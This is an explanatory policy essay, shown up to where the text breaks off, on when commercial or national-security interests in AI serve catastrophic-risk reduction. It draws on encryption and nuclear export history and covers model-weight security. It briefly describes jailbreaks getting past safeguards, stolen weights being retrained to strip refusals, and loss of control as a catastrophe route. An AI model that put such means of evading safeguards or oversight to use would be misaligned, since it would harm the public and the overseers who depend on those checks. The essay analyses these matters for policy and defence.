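# When commercial and national-security interests in AI conflict: whose interests serve safety

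## What firms and states want from AI, and how to judge who serves safety

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments buy it and restrict who else may have it. Companies tend to want wide markets and many developers building on their products, while states tend to want to keep powerful technology from rivals and guard their secrets. These aims are often compatible, but they have conflicted over chip sales to China, models that anyone may download, military contracts, and what to tell the public about AI's dangerous abilities.

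Some of these conflicts bear on catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Commercial interest is what raises a firm's revenue, market share or valuation, whatever its leaders say they value. National-security interest is what a state's defence, intelligence and export-control bodies seek in order to keep an advantage over rivals and protect the country. Neither is the same as safety, so the question is how often, and why, either one produces it.

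### Weights, compute, safeguards and export controls

A current AI model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a strength expressed as a number. Training adjusts these numbers until the model makes fewer mistakes. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who holds them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and cannot later recall them.

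Training compute is the computation used to make a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Chips are physical goods from a small number of makers, so a government can hope to count them and stop them at a border, which it can hardly do with a file. A laboratory short of chips can partly make up for the shortage through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy much of its ability. Most disputes involve frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

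Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as making a biological weapon. Users find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past them. Developers have made this harder, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. The developer of a closed model can at least fix a weakness for every user at once.

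An export control requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian goods with military uses. A November 2026 rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and adds a licence requirement for five other countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that officials consider a security concern. The controls can cover AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 the government applied them to Anthropic's newest models (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

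### Why firms spread technology and security agencies withhold it

An AI developer pays to train a model before earning anything from it, and each additional customer helps cover that cost. Outside developers are worth even more than ordinary customers because they build products on the model, bring in their own users and then find it hard to switch. Commercial interests therefore tend to favour diffusion, the spread of chips, models or know-how to more users, firms and countries. But a firm that sells access to a closed model does not want competitors to have the weights, and it can be as secretive about them as a government.

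Competition also pushes firms to move quickly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many AI firms the most pressing threat to survival is falling behind competitors, since liability for a catastrophe is rare and uncertain. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over costs it no more than one that would bankrupt it once. But a dangerous product can also drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and Bengio and colleagues include reputational, legal and commercial concerns among the pressures that now push frontier companies to deploy their models safely.

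A security agency, by contrast, wants an advantage over a rival, and that advantage lasts only while the rival lacks the technology. Its natural policy is therefore denial, which means keeping the technology out of the rival's hands. Secrecy supports denial, because a rival who learns of a new capability can copy it or prepare a defence. The agency also loses little by blocking a sale, since the lost revenue is somebody else's, but its officials take the blame if they allow a sale and the chips turn up in a hostile army.

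But denial and secrecy also carry risks, because rivals who cannot see what a state is building may assume the worst. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares ways of organising AI development. It finds that companies have incentives to race, but the main risk it identifies in a national project is that other states would expect its owner to use advanced AI against their security and sovereignty.

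### The splits within industry and within government

The AI industry includes businesses that sell different things. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever more people run models, including models they downloaded free. A closed developer sells access to its model and loses customers to a free model that is nearly as good. An open-weight developer gains from adoption and from outsiders' work on its model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accordingly lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and the model-hosting company Hugging Face as favouring open weights.

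Firms do not always stay in these camps. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models too early. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories and summarised their argument that American leadership depends on a broad open ecosystem and that open weights strengthen competition in chips, cloud computing and applications. Constantin (2026) noted early on, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and that these closed-model leaders would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI then signed, as TechRadar reported in *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*, but Anthropic did not. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines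 national security priorities* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had lobbied for a ban.

The industry split over chips again that September, when the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to remove three export-control bills from the annual defence bill. One would give Congress time to review licences for sensitive chips bound for adversaries, another would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the third would require companies to track their AI chips. The association said the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported that Anthropic supported all three and resigned its membership. This is not clear evidence that Anthropic put safety ahead of commerce,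 because it does not live by selling chips and it competes with Chinese laboratories, so the bills would do it little harm and would hamper its rivals. OpenAI was in a broadly similar position but was still a member of the association, so commercial interest is evidently only a rough guide to what a given firm will do.

Interests also differ within governments. A commerce ministry is responsible for exports and trade relations. The US Commerce Department promotes sales abroad, but it also licenses them through BIS and tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A defence ministry wants the best tools for its own forces and worse ones for the enemy's. An intelligence agency wants to learn about rivals and protect its sources, and may sometimes prefer to watch a suspicious buyer than to expose one.

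In 2026 several American departments disagreed over how to handle Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia suspected of diverting chips to China. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing six unnamed sources, reported that President Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled each time. Lutnick reportedly warned of a trade war with China. The secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and State, the trade representative and the director of national intelligence had pressed for controls. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, explained that Commerce could hold out because it leads the committee that jointly decides on blacklisting. The Commerce Department denied that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, but Bessent said publicly that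 four departments had favoured a listing for months "but Commerce has the pen" (quoted in Rupar, 2026). Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, according to Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*.

So a sentence such as "the government wanted denial" should name the office that wanted it. The Treasury, an economic ministry, sided with the military here. Security officials also sometimes aim their tools at domestic firms. Emil Michael of the Pentagon, for example, has described export controls as a way to keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

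### Four routes to catastrophe

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, divide the danger into four. With small changes of wording, they are:

- Misuse: malicious or careless people use AI to cause catastrophic harm, for instance with a biological weapon.
- Loss of control: AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and people have no clear way to regain it.
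- War or racing between powers: states fight over AI or with it, or hurry so much to stay ahead that they skip precautions.
- Seizure of power: a person, group or government uses AI to gain a hold over others that they cannot undo.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys more than half a dozen other ways to divide the risks, one of which gives accidents inside organisations their own category. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition may weaken safeguards and that misuse may involve autonomous systems, so the routes should not be treated as mutually exclusive or independent. A lower risk from one route can also mean a higher risk from another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that if researchers learned that a takeover by disobedient AI was unrealistic, the chance of catastrophic misuse might go up,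 because a highly capable system that reliably obeys is a better weapon.

An invented case shows how one policy can do both good and harm. A country's leading laboratory sells a powerful model worldwide, and the government orders it to stop foreign sales and keep the model's abilities secret. Suppose that before the order, the yearly chance of catastrophe was 3 in 1,000 through misuse and 2 in 1,000 through war. With fewer buyers, the chance of misuse falls to 1 in 1,000. But a neighbouring state no longer knows what the model can do, so it rushes its own military programme, and the chance of war rises to 5 in 1,000. If the two disasters are equally bad, the order has raised the total risk from 5 to 6 in 1,000. Suppose instead that the neighbour was already racing, and the chance of war was 4 in 1,000 before the order and 5 after it. The same order has then lowered the total from 7 to 6.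 Whether the order reduces the total risk therefore depends on what the neighbour would have done without it.

In Barnett and Scher's ratings of possible futures, neither the one closest to commercial interests nor the one closest to national-security interests is safer on every risk. For a "light-touch" world, in which private firms carry on with little state intervention, they rate loss of control and misuse as high risks, and war and harmful lock-in as medium ones. For a US national project that races for control of AI development, they rate misuse as low and the other three as high. These ratings are two researchers' judgements, and both researchers favour an international halt, which they rate as safer than either future.

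### How to judge a case

Four questions, asked in the same order, make one dispute comparable with another:

1. What did each side want?
2. What happened?
3. Which side's preferred outcome lowered expected catastrophic harm compared with the other's, and by which route?
4. Did that match follow from the side's standing incentives, or from circumstance?

Expected harm is the chance of each catastrophe multiplied by its size, added up over the routes. Nobody can estimate these figures with confidence, but the direction of the effect is often clear on one route and disputed on another, and a verdict should reflect that. The comparison is always with what would otherwise have happened. Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to open-weight models under the name "marginal risk", the extent to which a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn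 that small increases can accumulate into a large one, even if each looks acceptable alone. The side whose preference is safer may still favor a dangerous outcome, because the third question compares the two preferences with each other, not with the best policy available.

Judging whose interests serve safety requires separating motive, interest and effect. Motive is what the people involved care about, interest is what their organisation stands to gain, and effect is what the outcome does to the risk. Motive doesn't determine effect, because sincere people can raise the risk and greedy people can lower it. Public argument constantly mixes the three. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies presenting themselves as essential to national security, and notes that Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. Caputo and Curi reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's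 chief executive, has argued that selling China less powerful chips protects American security by keeping China dependent. A company with chips to sell would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The fourth question helps predict whether others can rely on a company's interests to keep serving safety. A company that guards its weights because theft would cost it money will have the same reason to guard them next year, whereas one that backs a safety rule because the rule happens to burden a competitor may change its mind when it overtakes that competitor.

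Even a careful set of verdicts will not yield a statistical law. If ten disputes went seven to three in favour of states, that would mean little, since ten tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads about 17 per cent of the time. A worse problem is that quarrels reach the newspapers while quiet agreements and classified decisions mostly do not, so the famous cases over-represent open conflict and the people who talk to reporters. Anthropic, Nvidia and one American administration also recur in these cases, and a single change of personnel could have altered several outcomes together. The catastrophe in question has not occurred in any of them, so each verdict rests on an estimate of risk. A single well-documented case can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as that security agencies always make AI safer, and show why the claim failed.

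## Two earlier conflicts: encryption software and nuclear plants

Governments and firms quarrelled over dangerous exports long before AI. In the 1990s American software companies wanted to sell strong encryption to the whole world, and the US government restricted its export. In the 1970s makers of nuclear equipment wanted to sell power stations and fuel plants to developing countries, and the US government tried to stop the riskiest of those sales. The sellers probably had the safer preference on encryption, but American security officials had it on fuel plants.

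### The 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. US law treated encryption products as munitions, so firms needed a State Department licence to export them. From 1992, firms could export mass-market programs much more easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports finding no analysis to support the 40-bit limit and describes it as most likely a political compromise.

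A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a single $83,000 graphics computer to test 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key at that speed would take about 15 days, and the student found the right one after eight days. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion of the student's computers would need about 13 million billion years to try them all, nearly a million times the age of the universe. Faster machines therefore soon put 40-bit keys within an amateur's reach but make no practical difference to the security of 128-bit keys.

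Firms disliked the export limit because about half of American information technology sales went to foreign customers. Writing a second, stronger version for the home market was cheap, but marketing and supporting two versions was expensive, so many vendors sold the weak one everywhere. Netscape, whose browser was among the most popular of the time, offered Americans a strong version in a box and a 40-bit version as a free download, and far more of them used the download. The National Research Council concluded that export rules had in practice reduced the availability of strong encryption inside the United States, where it was legal. The vendors' commercial interest was in selling one product worldwide, and many would settle for a weak one if the rules prevented them from exporting a strong one.

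### The case for the controls

In the mid-1990s, a significant fraction of the foreign communications that American intelligence agencies intercepted was unencrypted. A State Department official told the courts that encryption could hide the messages of foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers. The National Research Council accepted that export controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American products dominated the world market, and very few foreign vendors built encryption into ordinary programs. People could download separate encryption software from the internet, but it was less convenient and less widely used. The controls did not work against the major powers, which used their own ciphers. They therefore exposed smaller states and careless criminals more than the governments most able to fight a catastrophic war.

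The police were also worried about encryption. Louis Freeh (1997), in *Encryption*, told the Senate as director of the FBI that uncrackable encryption put some of the bureau's most reliable investigative techniques at risk. The Office of the Attorney General gave Congress the example of a bomb plot that the FBI broke up, with the help of court-authorised surveillance, while the conspirators were mixing the explosives. Encryption might have kept that plot hidden. These dangers were real, and they count in favour of the controls when the concern is catastrophe through misuse.

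### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the government offered to let firms export strong encryption if it could still be wiretapped. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T had announced a telephone scrambler that nobody could then feasibly break. Officials persuaded the company to replace its cipher with one designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and in return agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new devices at over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model. The government's purchase had been enough to give a large firm a commercial interest in selling encryption that the government could wiretap.

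The new device contained the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies each held half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. Before a conversation, the chips exchanged a 128-bit block of data. The block contained the sending chip's 32-bit serial number, the conversation's 80-bit key in encrypted form, and a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the other data so that the receiving chip could detect tampering. Police who intercepted the block could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their halves of that chip's key, and use the combined key to decrypt the conversation. A chip would not decrypt anything until it received a block with a valid checksum.

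Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, experimented with a related device that the NSA had lent him and found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. It had 16 bits, which allow only 65,536 values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which would take about that many attempts. The chip at the other end would accept the false block too, but the police would find no usable key in it. This would give the user the NSA's strong cipher without the back door.

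The government's standards institute, NIST (1994), replied that the system had met its basic design objective and was still the only technology of its kind. Blaze thinks that Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. It required a special chip just as encryption was becoming almost free in software, and it gathered users' keys into a database that spies would want to steal. Criminals also had no reason to choose a device whose encryption the government had said it would be able to undo. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it.

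### How the controls ended

Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had clearance to see classified material, so the agencies could not easily dismiss its conclusions as uninformed. The committee called the needs of police and intelligence agencies legitimate, but found that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It also rejected the idea that business and security were opposed, because encryption that protects banks, the power grid and air traffic control serves national security too. It recommended that the government relax the export controls without abolishing them, allow easy export of products with 56-bit keys, and stop pushing key escrow. The remaining controls would give the agencies time to develop new methods.

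Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program, and the State Department told him he would need a licence to publish it, or even the paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (May 1999), Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for a divided appeals court that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express scientific ideas. The court held that the licensing scheme violated the constitutional protection of free speech because it gave officials unlimited discretion over that expression, set no firm final deadline and allowed no judicial review.

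That opinion stood for less than five months. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the court returned the case to the lower court in April 2000. According to Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein lost in 2003 because the judge found that he no longer had standing to sue. The litigation may have led the government to loosen the rules sooner, but it left no appeals-court precedent that source code is protected speech.

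The government had already loosened the controls at the end of 1998, when it allowed exports of 56-bit encryption to customers worldwide and of stronger encryption to banks and a few other sectors. In January 2000 it removed most of the remaining restrictions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) lists the changes. After a technical review, firms could export encryption of any key length to non-government customers in all but seven countries, which the government considered sponsors of terrorism. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. People who published free source code only had to send officials a copy or its internet address. The government thus stopped trying to delay the spread of encryption but could still examine new products, which the National Research Council had identified as the other purpose of the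 controls.

### FREAK and Logjam

Engineers who wrote the standards for secure web traffic in the 1990s included weak "export-grade" ciphers to comply with the law. Many administrators left those ciphers switched on for another 15 years after the rules ended so that old software would still work.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The site replies with a 512-bit key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, and a bug in the browser makes it accept the key. The difference in length between this key and a 40-bit one overstates the difference in strength, because an attacker can break an RSA key by factoring a large number into two primes, which is much quicker than trying every key. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective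 on the Use of Export Cryptography*, put the cost of breaking a site's 512-bit key at about $100.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to see how many sites were vulnerable to the attack. On 3 March, the weak keys were accepted by 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust, 26.3 per cent of all secure web servers, and 9.6 per cent of those at the million most popular web addresses. A week later, 6.5 per cent of the servers with trusted certificates still accepted them. The websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still among the vulnerable sites.

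That May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) disclosed Logjam, which exploited a flaw in the standard itself and attacked a different way of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4 per cent of the top million sites, 3.4 per cent of sites with trusted certificates and 14.8 per cent of mail servers that use encryption. Most of the vulnerable websites shared one of two 512-bit prime numbers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that after a week of computing for each prime, an individual connection could be broken in about 70 seconds.

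These percentages count servers that would have accepted a weak key, not actual attacks. Browser programmers and careless administrators share the blame. But Adrian judges that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules before engineers drafted the standard. Adrian and colleagues point out that officials had meant only the NSA to be able to break keys of this size. Within two decades, academics could break them too. Even ciphers that nobody weakened on purpose can fail, as AI models showed in December 2026 by finding flaws in cryptography now in use. A deliberate weakness makes that danger worse.

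On catastrophic risk, the firms' preference was probably safer than the government's, though not by a wide margin. Strong encryption makes it harder to sabotage a power grid or steal weapons research. It also causes police to miss some plots and stops spies from reading some military messages, and outsiders have no good measure of either. Blaze cites the official count for 2010, when American investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases and it never kept them from the evidence. That is reassuring about the police, but the count leaves out foreign intelligence and any wiretap that investigators did not bother to request. The firms' interest matched safety partly because customers wanted protection, which is a lasting reason. The match also depended on the government lifting its restrictions, since firms had been willing to sell weak 40-bit keys.

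### Reactors, fuel plants and the bomb

The weapons risk from civil nuclear power comes mainly from the plants that enrich and reprocess fuel, rather than from power stations. A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium that consists mostly of one rare form, uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise the proportion of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb typically about 90, but the same kind of machine can produce both. Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. Both kinds of plant have civil uses, so a government that buys one gains a way to make bomb material and can give an innocent explanation for having it.

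The United States at first spread nuclear technology itself for national-security reasons, and commercial vendors followed. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations. Over the following years the US government supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries and published much of the chemistry of reprocessing. It hoped to win friends in the Cold War and to get promises of peaceful use in return for help that other suppliers would soon be offering anyway.

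India showed the weakness of those promises. Canada had given it a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied the heavy water needed to run it. Indian engineers separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and on 18 May 1974 set off a nuclear explosion, which their government called peaceful. The material came through government aid rather than from a company seeking an export order.

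By then companies were seeking such orders too. West German industry had excellent reactors but a small home market, and in June 1975 the West German and Brazilian governments signed an agreement for up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. The agreement was worth several billion dollars and was widely called the nuclear deal of the century. The United States objected to the enrichment and reprocessing plants. German officials suspected the Americans of protecting Westinghouse, which had sold Brazil its first reactor. The United States had also helped bring about the deal when it stopped accepting new orders for enriched uranium in 1974, which gave Brazil a reason to want its own supply. West Germany refused to cancel the contract, but announced in 1977 that it would allow no more exports of reprocessing plants.

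France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea, which depended on American troops and on American loans for its reactors, gave up its plant in early 1976 under pressure from the United States and never built a bomb. Pakistan refused, so the United States pressed France, which stopped the project in 1978. By then the French contractor had handed over most of the plans.

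The cancelled sale slowed Pakistan's plutonium route and delayed its weapons programme, but Pakistan still got the bomb by enriching uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a supplier to a European enrichment company, had returned home at the end of 1975 with the company's centrifuge designs. Pakistan bought parts from firms in Europe and elsewhere, and tested weapons in 1998. The United States cut off aid over the enrichment programme in 1979, but restored it on a large scale in 1981. Officials who wanted to keep Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons had lost to others with a more urgent security interest, which was getting Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

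The lasting result of these years was the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, and in 1978 an enlarged group of 15 published common export guidelines. The guidelines required international inspection of exported nuclear items and asked suppliers to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. Until then, a supplier that refused a sale could expect to lose it to a competitor, but once the main suppliers had agreed to refuse the same sales, each could be cautious without losing the business to another. The group has still made exceptions for strategic reasons. In 2008, at Washington's urging, it exempted India from its rule against supplying countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear sites.

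### Whether civil nuclear help spreads the bomb

Most countries that received civil nuclear exports never sought weapons, so anecdotes cannot settle how much difference the exports made. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb in a given year, after allowing for other influences such as wealth, industry and military threats. The association was especially strong for countries that had recently been in military disputes. About 80 per cent of the countries that began a weapons programme had received civil help first. The four exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such help was available. The association held even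 for apparently harmless assistance such as training scientists.

A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil nuclear help, so some of this correlation may exist because the ambition led to the agreement. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributes the danger more narrowly to "sensitive" help, meaning bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants.

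Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that from 1954 to 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes, meaning a power reactor running or under construction, were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such a programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also draws the attention of foreign governments and inspectors. It also gives a country more to lose from sanctions if it depends on imported fuel and equipment. South Korea's retreat fits this account well.

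The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind while Miller counted only power programmes. India's plutonium, for example, came from a research reactor, which would appear in Fuhrmann's data but would not count as an energy programme in Miller's. Together with Kroenig's finding, the two results suggest that a supplier can sell power reactors under inspection at fairly low risk but should refuse to sell fuel plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar policy.

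The American preference for denying other countries fuel plants lowered the risk of catastrophe, chiefly by reducing the number of states that could turn a regional war into a nuclear one. This preference was lasting because the United States wanted few nuclear rivals, although other security aims sometimes overrode it. The exporters' incentives were just as stable, because they earned money from a plant and bore almost none of the danger if its owner made a bomb. Their governments backed them for the sake of jobs and influence, so the conflict was mainly between states, with firms on one side.

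### What separates the cases

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. A stronger cipher makes a bank and its customers safer, and the chief losers are those who wanted to read the bank's messages. Customers for encryption therefore asked for safety, though vendors responded imperfectly. A nuclear reprocessing plant gives its owner fuel, but a neighbouring country may one day face a bomb made from the plutonium. Because the buyer gets the benefit and others bear the risk, neither buyer nor seller has much reason to ask for safety.

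Denying rivals a technology also depends on whether they can make it themselves. Cryptographers had published strong ciphers, and by March 1996 a security company, Trusted Information Systems, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. The National Research Council found from the manuals of foreign products that many were badly made, so the controls still had some effect, but they could not have worked for long. The chemistry of reprocessing was also public, but a working plant needed special equipment and experience that only a handful of countries could supply. A few governments meeting in London could restrict that trade, which they could never have done with software.

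Leaked software is also harder to contain than a nuclear plant. One copy of an encryption program taken abroad could become millions, and no government could recall them, but France could stop work on a plant in Pakistan before it was finished. Nuclear designs are more like software because they can be copied, and Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Because such leaks can't be reversed, denying access is more valuable before a leak and nearly worthless afterward. By the late 1990s strong encryption was already widely available, and American controls mostly burdened law-abiding customers. Enrichment technology was still scarce in the 1970s, which is why Khan's theft mattered so much.

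AI resembles both cases. Model weights spread like encryption software, while governments can control chips in roughly the way they controlled nuclear fuel plants. It is harder to say in general whether a model mainly protects its users, because finding software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

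## Protecting model weights from theft

Firms and security agencies both want to stop spies and criminals from stealing a frontier model's weights. They disagree about how much to spend on protection and who should pay. A firm considers its own losses from a theft, but much of the harm would fall on other people.

### What a thief gains

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

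The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. The filters that screen customers' requests run on the developer's computers, not on the stolen copy, and further training can remove the refusals that the developer built into the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The developer could not cut off the thief's access by closing an account, as it could with a customer.

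Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But RAND counted at least one permanent leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Its examples came from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of known thefts by states is only mildly reassuring, because many national-security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

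### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

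| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, checks on insiders, two independent layers of defence |
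| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers of defence |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight layers of defence |

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier weights take up terabytes, while a model's written answers are tiny. Copying two terabytes would take about 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second but about 23 days at a megabyte per second, which gives defenders time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) develops a related scheme to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them very useful and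 nearly painless, while others thought they would badly disrupt ordinary use without stopping thieves.

RAND concluded that SL5, the top security level, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national-security community. Experts disagreed about this. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since offered a first version of a detailed standard for SL5.

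### Where the laboratories stand

Companies say much more about their planned security than about their current security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation nonprofit METR, found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' policies. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, pointed out that no laboratory publicly states its actual security level. The speaker also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops, which RAND's second security level already rules out.

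Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been one of the more specific company plans for adding precautions as models improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the version then in force. Under its ASL-3 standard (Anthropic's numbers are separate from RAND's), Anthropic aimed to resist organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, but only those state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It expected to need protection against state-level theft later, especially if AI began to speed up AI development dramatically. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside critique that predates the policy's 2026 revision, noted that only Anthropic said it wanted to keep states out, and judged that it was not on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4.

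*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach that April, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day it launched. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations. The group gained use of the model, which is much less serious than taking its weights, but the episode suggests that even a restricted release can have weak points outside the company.

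Outsiders also can't easily hold companies to their security plans, because the companies write the plans themselves and can change them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the published frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. The institute credited Anthropic for committing to outside audits, but urged it to reverse part of its latest policy revision.

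### Why a firm spends too little

A firm that considers only its own finances will stop adding security when another dollar of spending would prevent less than a dollar of its own expected losses. Society would want the firm to keep spending as long as each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of expected losses overall, including losses to others.

In an example with invented numbers, a theft of model weights would cost a firm $2 billion in lost business and society as a whole $20 billion, including the firm's loss. The yearly chance of theft is 10 per cent, and the firm can buy four security upgrades, one after another.

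| Upgrade | Yearly cost | Chance of theft | Firm's expected saving | Everyone's expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter access rules | $20 million | falls from 10% to 6% | $80 million | $800 million |
| Checks on insiders | $40 million | falls from 6% to 3% | $60 million | $600 million |
| Special hardware | $100 million | falls from 3% to 1% | $40 million | $400 million |
| Isolated data centre | $300 million | falls from 1% to 0.5% | $10 million | $100 million |

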